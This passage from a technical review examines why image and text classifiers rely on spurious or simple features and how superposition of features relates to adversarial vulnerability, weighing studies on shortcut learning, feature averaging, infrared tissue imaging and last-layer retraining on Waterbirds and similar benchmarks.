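$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1 .$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Switching a picture to the opposite background then lowers its score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 into −0.2. As the exceptions become as common as the usual cases, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. The bounds assume the weight growth that Nagarajan and colleagues observed but did not explain.

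The second reason, a statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start of training, every picture has about the same loss, so all pictures contribute about equally to the first steps. If the background matches the label in 90% of pictures, these steps add 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the weight of background for every 1 they add to the weight of shape. Later steps correct this only slowly, because the gradients shrink as the classifier gets better.

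For the smallest task, the whole course of training has an exact solution. With the loss $e^{-y f(x)}$, continuous gradient descent from zero weights gives, at time $t$,

$$\frac{w_{\text{background}}}{w_{\text{shape}}} = \frac{\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)}{\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)} .$$

For $p = 0.9$, the ratio is 0.46 at time 10, 0.17 at time 1,000 and 0.08 at time 1,000,000. Halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. At these ratios, the model still classifies a cow on sand correctly, but the cow's score is lower than it should be. At a ratio of 0.17, a background cue about six times as strong as any in training would reverse the answer.

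To separate the two reasons in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as common as the other. Duplicates leave the positions of the examples unchanged, so they add a statistical skew without a geometric one. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than those trained on the balanced set.

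These results also show that a linear network with no special preference for strong inputs can still pick up a cue because of how the training examples are arranged or how often they occur. The theory of Hermann and colleagues therefore does not rule out such failures in linear networks. The bounds apply only to linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues stress that no single mechanism explains every failure.

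### Simple features take up more of the representation

Training can favour simple features even when the network must also use complex ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input. Even after a network had learned all of them, simple features took up substantially more of its representation than complex ones. A feature's share also depended on how common it was in the training data and when the network learned it.

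Learning order explains part of the gap, because networks tend to learn simple features first. The gap narrowed when researchers trained a network on the hard feature beforehand, but *Representation biases* (2025) reports that order does not explain all of it. Another possible reason is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent, whereas the natural ways of encoding a linear feature are all equivalent.

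This bias doesn't cause mistakes by itself, since these networks learned to compute the complex features, but it makes representations harder to interpret. A researcher who looks only at the largest differences in the activations may find the simple feature and miss a complex one that matters just as much for the answer.

### Merging several features into one

Training can also combine features that would be safer kept separate. Suppose a network must separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, and the first group contains aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. For that group, it could learn five separate detectors or one that adds up the evidence for all five classes. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent learns the combined detector.

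In their setting, the data form $k$ clusters with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ in $d$ dimensions. The centres are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt{d}$, and each example is a centre plus random noise. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class, in roughly balanced numbers. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns only the two classes. After training, it classifies new examples almost perfectly, and the weights of each hidden unit point approximately towards the average of all the centres in one class. Up to a constant factor, the network computes

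$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in +} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in -} \mu_j \cdot x\Big).$$

An input at the first positive centre has a score of $d$. An attacker can move it a little away from every positive centre and towards every negative one, by a fraction $c$ of each. This lowers the score by $ckd$, so the answer changes once $c$ exceeds $1/k$. The whole change has length

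$$\frac{1}{k}\sqrt{kd} = \sqrt{d/k}.$$

A network with a separate detector for each cluster can withstand changes of order $\sqrt{d}$, larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. In such a network, moving the input away from the centres of the other positive clusters has no effect, because their detectors are already inactive.

Adding up features made the classifier more robust in the example with 49 complex features because every cow had all 49, so an attacker had to change them all. Here each example has only one of its class's features, and a network that adds up all of them lets an attacker exploit the absent ones.

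Training the network with finer labels, one for each cluster, solves the problem in this setting. Gradient descent then finds separate detectors, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a network that classifies the clusters correctly but is as fragile as the averaging one, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions causes the weakness with two labels and helps to prevent it with $k$ labels.

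The proof requires conditions that real image classifiers do not meet. Only the first layer learns, it starts from very small weights, and the number of dimensions must be at least of the order of $k^{10}$ for $k$ clusters. With ten clusters that is ten billion, up to a constant, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The same averaging still appeared in the paper's simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. In its experiments with ResNet-18 on digits and on CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten classes were more robust at separating two groups than networks trained only on the two groups.

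However, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already learn from ten labels and are still easy to fool. Networks may still merge features within a class, such as the front and side views of a car, but nobody has shown that this accounts for most of their fragility.

### Infrared images of tissue

Most research on simplicity bias uses artificial data or everyday photographs. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case in medical imaging. The researchers photographed prostate tissue in ten infrared bands, which carry chemical information, then stained the same tissue with pathologists' usual dyes and photographed it in ordinary colour. A ResNet-50 learned to detect tumours in small patches of each kind of image.

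| Input to the network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue, colour | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared, ten bands | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Infrared translated into a stained-looking image | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| Infrared compressed to three channels, best of three methods | 86.1% | 74.3% |

The infrared network did worse, although its images contained the necessary information. A second network could translate them into images that looked stained, and a classifier trained on these did almost as well as one trained on images of real stained tissue. Compressing the ten infrared bands to three did not help, so the extra inputs were probably not the problem.

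The infrared network had learned almost nothing useful from the spatial structure of the tissue. When Oh and colleagues averaged each patch into a single spectrum and trained a new network on the result, test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Doing the same with stained tissue lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Distorting colour, texture and shape in turn gave similar results, with colour accounting for 79% of the infrared network's total response and texture for 1%.

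Their explanation is that the infrared spectrum is easy to extract and predicts tumours well. The spectrum alone is enough to classify 82.6% of the training patches correctly. Once a network has learned to use it, few errors remain to push training towards shapes and textures. The network fits many of the remaining patches using small spectral variations that do not carry over to new patients. The colours of stained tissue predict tumours less well, so a network trained on them has to learn other features too. Consistent with this explanation, networks trained on a single infrared band relied less on fine spatial detail when the band was more informative.

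The spectrum reflects the chemistry of the tissue, so it is not a spurious cue. This may be why the usual remedies for shortcuts helped so little. The best general method that Oh and colleagues tried on the infrared images raised test accuracy to 80.4%, still below the accuracy with the translated images. Combining the infrared and translated images gave 84.7%, slightly higher than with real stained tissue.

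The evidence that simplicity bias is the cause is mostly indirect. The translating network learned from pairs of infrared and stained images, so the classifier that used its output benefited from extra training information. The tissue came from only 14 patients, and the labels came from stained images, which may favour networks trained on stained images. Oh and colleagues also cite a study of infrared prostate images, labelled pixel by pixel, in which spatial context did improve the results. They suggest that with such detailed labels, a network has more errors left to correct after it has learned the spectrum.

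## Does storing many features in few dimensions make networks easy to fool?

Training determines which features a network learns and how it arranges them. A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the layer represents more than 512 features as directions, some of those directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. An attacker may then be able to change the network's estimate of one feature by changing unrelated features.

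### How features interfere with each other

As before, suppose the activations are a sum of each feature's strength times its direction, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, with directions of length 1. To read feature $j$, the next layer measures how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the correct value. The second is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. If all the directions are at right angles, every $v_i \cdot v_j$ is zero and the reading is exact.

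In the smallest case, a network stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, so that $h = a_1 - a_2$. It reads the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8, the network correctly reads 0.8 and 0. If both are active at strength 0.8, they cancel and both readings are 0. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25% of inputs, so storing both is much better on average than dropping one. This depends on the ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that as the two features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers them almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each.

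An attacker can choose inputs on which many features interfere with one another. Suppose 100 other features each overlap a target feature's direction by 0.1. An ordinary image might activate three of them with a strength of 1, which adds 0.3 to the target's reading, and the network can learn to subtract that much. But suppose an attacker can change every feature by 0.05. Changing the target directly moves its reading by 0.05. Changing the other 100 moves it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, ten times as much, because the small changes add up just as tiny changes to pixels do. If some of the overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features.

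The attacker's advantage depends on how we limit the attack. The example limits the change to each feature separately. If we limited the straight-line length of the whole change instead, moving 100 features by 0.05 each would be a change of length 0.5, and a change of that length to the target alone would also move its reading by 0.5. The best mixture of the two would move it by about 0.71. In general, if $n$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the best attack of a given length moves a reading $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far as changing the target alone by the same length.

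### Small networks with too many features

The link between superposition and adversarial examples comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer activations and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature in $x$ is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. When every feature was always active, a network with two hidden activations stored the two most important of five features at right angles and ignored the others. At a sparsity of 80% it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

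The researchers then attacked such networks with input changes limited to 10% of the average input length. They calculated the change that would move each feature's reading the most, then used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because when features are sparse, superposition can be the best solution on average even with unlimited data.

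Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. If it does contribute, they would expect robust networks to perform worse, because they have to give up some features, and to be easier to interpret. They would also expect attacks to transfer between networks if the data determine how features are arranged. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with 80% of the input's length.

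Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis (2025) extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden activations, and varied the share of features active on an average input from 100% down to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. The exception was a dip in vulnerability around the point where features formed opposite pairs, which Gorton and Lewis could not explain.

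Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is, since an attacker has fewer active ReLUs to exploit when fewer features are active. They trained a second set of networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension.

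Part of this drop could come from how they counted features. They added up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, assuming that each stored feature has a length of about 1. But Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes this count. If adversarial training shortened every direction from 1 to 0.8, a count of 4 features per dimension would fall to 2.56, although the network still stored the same features at the same angles. Gorton and Lewis do report that the robust networks and the ordinary ones arranged their features in strikingly similar ways. The robust networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so something else must have changed.

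### Estimating superposition in image networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Both of the studies that tried this used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a small number of features, which it chooses from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

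Here $z$ holds the strengths of the dictionary's features, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The dictionary has more features than the layer has activations, so the autoencoder can represent features in superposition. Training lowers the reconstruction error $\|h - h'\|^2$ plus a penalty on the features' total strength, which keeps most strengths at zero. Another version has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features.

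Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders of both kinds on ImageNet classifiers from a public collection. One classifier was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially against changes of length 1, 3 or 5. Autoencoders allowed the same number of features reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take lower error as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more superposition has more features to reconstruct, more of them are active at once, and their overlaps make them harder to tell apart. They could not think of another change to the network that would lower the error.

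However, adversarial training might lower the autoencoder's error by leaving fewer features active on each image, without reducing the overlap between them. For example, two layers could each store 512 features at right angles, with no superposition. If an image activates six features in the first layer and 40 in the second, an autoencoder limited to eight features per image can reconstruct the first layer perfectly but not the second.

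The paper also makes an error in describing these classifiers. It calls them ResNet-18s but lists their four stages as having 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 output channels, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. Whether the name or the list is wrong doesn't affect the trend across the classifiers, but it does affect how much superposition we should expect, because ImageNet's 1,000 class directions have to overlap in 512 dimensions but could all be at right angles in 2,048.

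Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active during an attack. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. But a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The autoencoders had learned from ordinary images, so they might need extra features to reconstruct any unusual image. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help rule this out.

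The more serious limitation is that Gorton and Lewis changed the robustness of image networks and then estimated superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. Their results might show that adversarial training affects representations, but they can't show that superposition made the ordinary classifier vulnerable.

Bereska and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a mixed result. They measured what share $p_i$ of the total strength in an autoencoder belongs to each feature, and defined the effective number of features as

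$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

If 100 features have equal shares, $F$ is 100. They divided $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer and counted any result above 1 as superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated well with the true level of superposition ($r = 0.94$).

They then trained networks adversarially on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. $F$ did not always fall, as it should have if robustness required less superposition. It rose to as much as twice its original value when networks had only two classes to distinguish, and often fell, by up to 60%, when they had ten. It also tended to fall in narrow networks and rise in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the later ones. These results may be compatible with what Gorton and Lewis found, since ImageNet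 has many more classes and leaves a network less spare capacity.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, and they conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. But even if superposition does cause vulnerability, a network could gain features and still become more robust, for example if adversarial training also made its early layers less sensitive to small changes in the image.

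Their measure also depends on how strongly each feature is represented, so it can miss overlap between features. Suppose a layer with 50 neurons stores 100 features, and one of them accounts for half of the total strength while the rest share the other half equally. $F$ is then about 20, and dividing by 50 gives 0.4, which would indicate no superposition even though 100 directions cannot all be at right angles in 50 dimensions.

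### Predicting an attack from the angles between features

Stevinson and colleagues didn't need an autoencoder because they studied the readout, where each class has a known direction. In their first toy task, each input contains several numbers per class, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest total. The network compresses the input into $m$ activations, $h = W_e x$, and computes a score for each of $k$ classes, $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions must overlap.

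In this task, researchers can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, whereas with photographs they have to assume that a small change leaves it the same. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

Suppose a network has three classes and two activations. It writes and reads evidence for cats along the direction (1, 0), for dogs along (0, 1), and for trucks along (1, −1)/√2. An input with 0.8 of cat evidence, 1 of dog evidence and no truck evidence gives a cat score of 0.8 and a dog score of 1, so the network correctly answers "dog". Adding 0.15 of truck evidence raises the cat score to 0.906 and lowers the dog score to 0.894. The network now answers "cat", although the input still contains more evidence for a dog than for anything else. With three activations and directions at right angles, adding truck evidence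 would not have changed either score.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the most damaging change for a network of this kind. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the gap between the target class $t$ and the original class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e \delta$. For a given length of $\delta$, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

In the example, the best way to turn a dog into a cat is to remove one unit of dog evidence and add 1.41 units of truck evidence for every unit of cat evidence added. The angles between the directions determine exactly how much truck evidence to add, even though it looks irrelevant.

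The attacks that projected gradient descent found closely matched this prediction. The cosine of the angle between two changes is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the predicted change and the attack, the cosine averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 activations, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random changes scored about 0. Two attacks that do not compute gradients matched the prediction less closely in the largest network, scoring 0.79 and 0.55.

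This agreement doesn't show that superposition made the networks vulnerable. The formula gives the best attack on any linear network, even one whose class directions are all at right angles, and a good search method should find that attack there too. The evidence for a causal role comes from experiments that varied the amount of compression.

When the network had as many activations as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. We would expect this because each score then depends only on the evidence for its own class, so any change large enough to alter the network's answer also changes the correct answer. With more classes than activations, robust accuracy fell quickly, as the table shows for changes of length 0.2.

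| Classes per activation | Robust accuracy with 2 activations | Robust accuracy with 5 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

The number of classes rises down each column too, and more classes mean more wrong answers for an attacker to aim for. That may be why the uncompressed network with five classes has lower robust accuracy than the one with two. But the number of classes can't explain most of the drop. A network with six classes and two activations reached 31.0%, while one with five classes and five activations reached 92.0%. Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class direction at right angles to the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then didn't change that class's inputs, so overlap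 clearly causes vulnerability in these toy networks.

### Why the same attack can fool two networks

The angles between features could also explain why attacks transfer. If one network's features are arranged as a rotated copy of another's, the angles between them are the same, although individual activations mean different things in each network. The most damaging change to the input depends only on those angles, so it is the same for both networks. Stevinson and colleagues proved this for their toy networks by applying a rotation $Q$ to both $W_e$ and the class directions, and showing that it cancels out of the formula because $Q^\top Q = I$.

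Different training runs may arrive at the same angles because training pushes apart features that often occur together, which are the most likely to interfere. The researchers tested this by training networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. In the first, inputs for different classes were active independently. In the second, the classes came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours were often active together. For each kind of data, the researchers compared the angles in 45 pairs of networks and tested whether attacks on one network fooled the other.

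| Training data | Correlation between the two networks' angles (6 classes, 2 activations) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent classes | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes active in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Attacks transferred more often when the data constrained the arrangement of features more. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by saying that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. In this account, which adds a step to theirs, similar data lead networks to arrange features at the same angles, and those angles create the same weaknesses. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could also explain why networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples learn the correct classes.

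The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse it, regardless of the network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be fragile in one network but robust in another that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision. If they are right, changing how a network represents its features could make it more robust, even if it uses the same features.

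### Narrowing the last layer of an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether this also holds for images by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other photo datasets. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the readout and varied its width. A narrower bottleneck forced the class directions closer together.

They then compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack. The first list estimates how much the change to the image raises or lowers each class's score. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for horses and raised the score for ships. The second list, computed from the readout's weights alone, gives the overlap between each class direction and $w_t - w_s$. The researchers left out the original and target classes, whose scores have to move in a particular direction for the attack to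 succeed.

With two activations for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the two lists had an average correlation of 0.89, so the angles in the readout predicted the side effects of an attack very well. With ten activations, the correlation was only 0.16. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 activations to 0.34 with 100. It also fell for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.33, although the network's ordinary accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%.

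Some of this correlation follows from the width of the bottleneck. The readout is linear, so the image affects the ten class scores only through the bottleneck's activations. With two activations, two numbers determine the changes in all ten scores. A successful attack has to move those two numbers roughly from the original class towards the target, which largely determines how the other eight scores change. With ten activations, an attack can also move in many other directions, so the prediction becomes less accurate. We would therefore expect a high correlation in a narrow bottleneck even if the network were vulnerable for some other reason.

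Predicting an attack's side effects also does not explain why the attack works. If overlapping class directions were the main reason these networks are easy to fool, a wider bottleneck should make them much harder to fool. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each colour value by up to 2 of 255 steps. It combines two sets of measurements, whose ordinary accuracies differ by at most about one percentage point.

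| Activations in the bottleneck | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between the two lists | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap fell by four fifths, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy rose by more than 31. The narrowest network still classified correctly under attack about 20% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with about 15% for the widest. By this measure, the widest network was slightly easier to fool, even though its readout had the least overlap.

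Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer a different objection, that narrow networks are fragile because they have less capacity. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, roughly in line with ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that a general loss of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. But the same figures are also evidence that overlap in the readout is not the main cause of the vulnerability.

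Superposition in earlier layers could still make the network easy to fool. The bottleneck controls only the directions of the ten classes at the end of the network. The layers before it may encode thousands of features, such as edges, fur and wheels, and interference between these features could distort what reaches the readout. Gorton and Lewis propose that an attacker can exploit interference in each layer in turn, so that errors accumulate. To test this, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between features throughout an image network, keep its accuracy about the same, and measure whether it became more robust.

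In a further experiment without a bottleneck, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. As the penalty grew, the final activations varied in fewer directions, with the number needed to account for 95% of the variance falling from 29 to 6. The correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that this common penalty may create vulnerabilities by accident. However, they don't report robust accuracy for these networks, so the experiment shows that the pattern of attacks changed but not whether attacks succeeded more often.

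The explanation of transfer also needs a test on image networks. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged the classes in similar ways, with cats closer to dogs, for example. But when the researchers started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. If attacks transfer because networks share angles in the readout, they should transfer less well between these more accurate networks, but the researchers report transfer rates only for the toy networks.

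Superposition can't explain every adversarial example, since random networks have them too. An attacker will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, so Stevinson and colleagues suggest that interference between features may matter most in networks with few dimensions for their features and be secondary in others.

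## Do networks misled by spurious cues lack the right features, or fail to use them?

Interference between features can explain some adversarial examples, but a network may also misclassify an unaltered picture of a waterbird on land as a landbird. It may never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the background. Researchers can tell these cases apart by freezing the network's representation and refitting only the readout.

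### A bird on the wrong background

The pictures in Waterbirds are composites, so researchers can change the background and keep the bird. In the original dataset from Sagawa and colleagues, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* trains a ResNet-50 on each of four versions of the dataset, then tests each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

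| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background agrees in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background agrees in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images whose background was misleading. It did very badly on such images in the test, but with the background removed it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds. It must therefore have had usable features for the birds.

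The network in the last row could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was only 75.2%. Backgrounds can lower a network's accuracy just because its training never required it to ignore them, so a low worst-group score doesn't prove that the network learned the spurious correlation.

### Refitting only the readout

As with the cow on the beach, changing the readout can correct the mistake without changing the representation. Suppose the first feature is +1 for a waterbird, and the second is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land then gives (1, −1). Readout weights of (1, 2) give a score of −1, or "landbird", while weights of (2, 0.5) give 1.5, or "waterbird". The same paper found that real networks come close to this simple addition, with the scores for a Waterbirds image roughly equal to the score for the bird alone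 plus the score for the background alone.

Training gives the background so much weight because this lowers the average loss when the background usually agrees with the bird. The usual loss, for a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a score $z$, is $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$. If the bird's weight is 2 and the background's is 0, every image has a loss of 0.127. Raising the background's weight to 1 changes the loss to 0.049 where the background agrees with the bird and 0.313 where it doesn't. If the background agrees in 95% of images, the average is 0.062, about half the loss without it. If it agrees in only 50%, the average is 0.181, so using the background increases the loss.

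Last-layer retraining takes advantage of this by fitting the new readout to a small set of held-out images in which every group is equally common. The researchers added a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They also averaged the weights from fits on ten random balanced subsets to make the result more stable.

They did this for Waterbirds and three other tasks. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a person in a photograph is blond, and only 1% of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it is to classify how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy of networks trained with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which aims for low loss in the worst group.

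| Task | Worst group, original readout | Worst group, new readout | Average, original readout | Average, new readout | Worst group, whole network trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

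A new readout had about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network, except on MultiNLI, where it was three points lower. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue helps.

If bad representations caused these mistakes, methods that prevent the mistakes should work by improving the representation. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy in the worst group, and Sagawa and colleagues' method reached 90.6%. After the researchers refitted both readouts on balanced data, ordinary training reached 91.1% and Sagawa's method 90.0%. Across six datasets, no specialised method was more than one or two points better than ordinary training once both had a new readout. On most datasets, the best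 networks trained to do well on the worst group gained nothing from a new readout, which suggests that their training had already found nearly the best readout weights. A strong penalty on large weights also tended to improve the original readout more than the features.

### What a successful refit leaves open

These results show that the representation was good enough, but it may still have contributed to the mistake. A linear score depends only on each feature's strength times its weight, so a representation of (1, −2) with weights of (1, 1) also scores −1. We could then say that the readout weights both features equally and the representation encodes the background too strongly. Refitting the readout would correct the mistake in either case.

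How much a feature varies can also affect which readout training finds. A feature that varies more needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so a penalty on large weights favours it. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes this advantage. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), whitening makes linear classifiers fitted to a representation less dependent on spurious cues.

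Waterbirds is also an easy test, because the networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted a readout to balanced data, and reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. This shows that training on misleading images did not destroy the bird features, but it is weak evidence on whether such training would have created them. Networks that started from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds.

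*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* provides better evidence from networks without pretraining. The researchers joined two small images, as Shah and colleagues did in their study of simplicity bias. The top half was the spurious cue, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the correct answer and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the cue matched the correct answer in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Even so, a new readout could recover the correct answer with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes.

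The car and truck features were easy to recover only when the spurious cue was wrong in at least 1% of the training images. A network can therefore encode a feature without using it at all in its answers, but if the cue is always right and much simpler than the feature, the representation may lack the feature in any usable form.

### When a new readout is not enough

The infrared tissue classifier described earlier may make mistakes for a similar reason, since it had learned almost nothing useful from the shapes in the tissue. A new readout can only reweight features the network has already learned.

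Two theoretical papers examine how training could lead to this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, training learns the spurious feature faster than the correct one if the spurious feature is common and strong enough by comparison. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for another task. It describes last-layer retraining as relying on the tenuous assumption that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly. But a network that learns the spurious feature first can still learn the correct one later, and the experiments above show that many do.

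The information may also be present in a form that a linear readout can't use. In the XOR problem, the label is positive if two features have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. A linear readout $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ would need positive scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative scores at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair of scores adds up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. One more layer would be enough to solve the problem.

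Texture bias shows how much refitting the readout can change a large classifier's behavior. When texture and shape disagreed, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting only its readout on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of paintings raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Both used the same pictures, so most of the difference between 34.0% and 81.4% must come from the earlier layers. With a mixture of ordinary and repainted pictures, the gap nearly disappeared. The network followed shape 30.6% of the time with a new readout and 34.7% when the whole network was trained.

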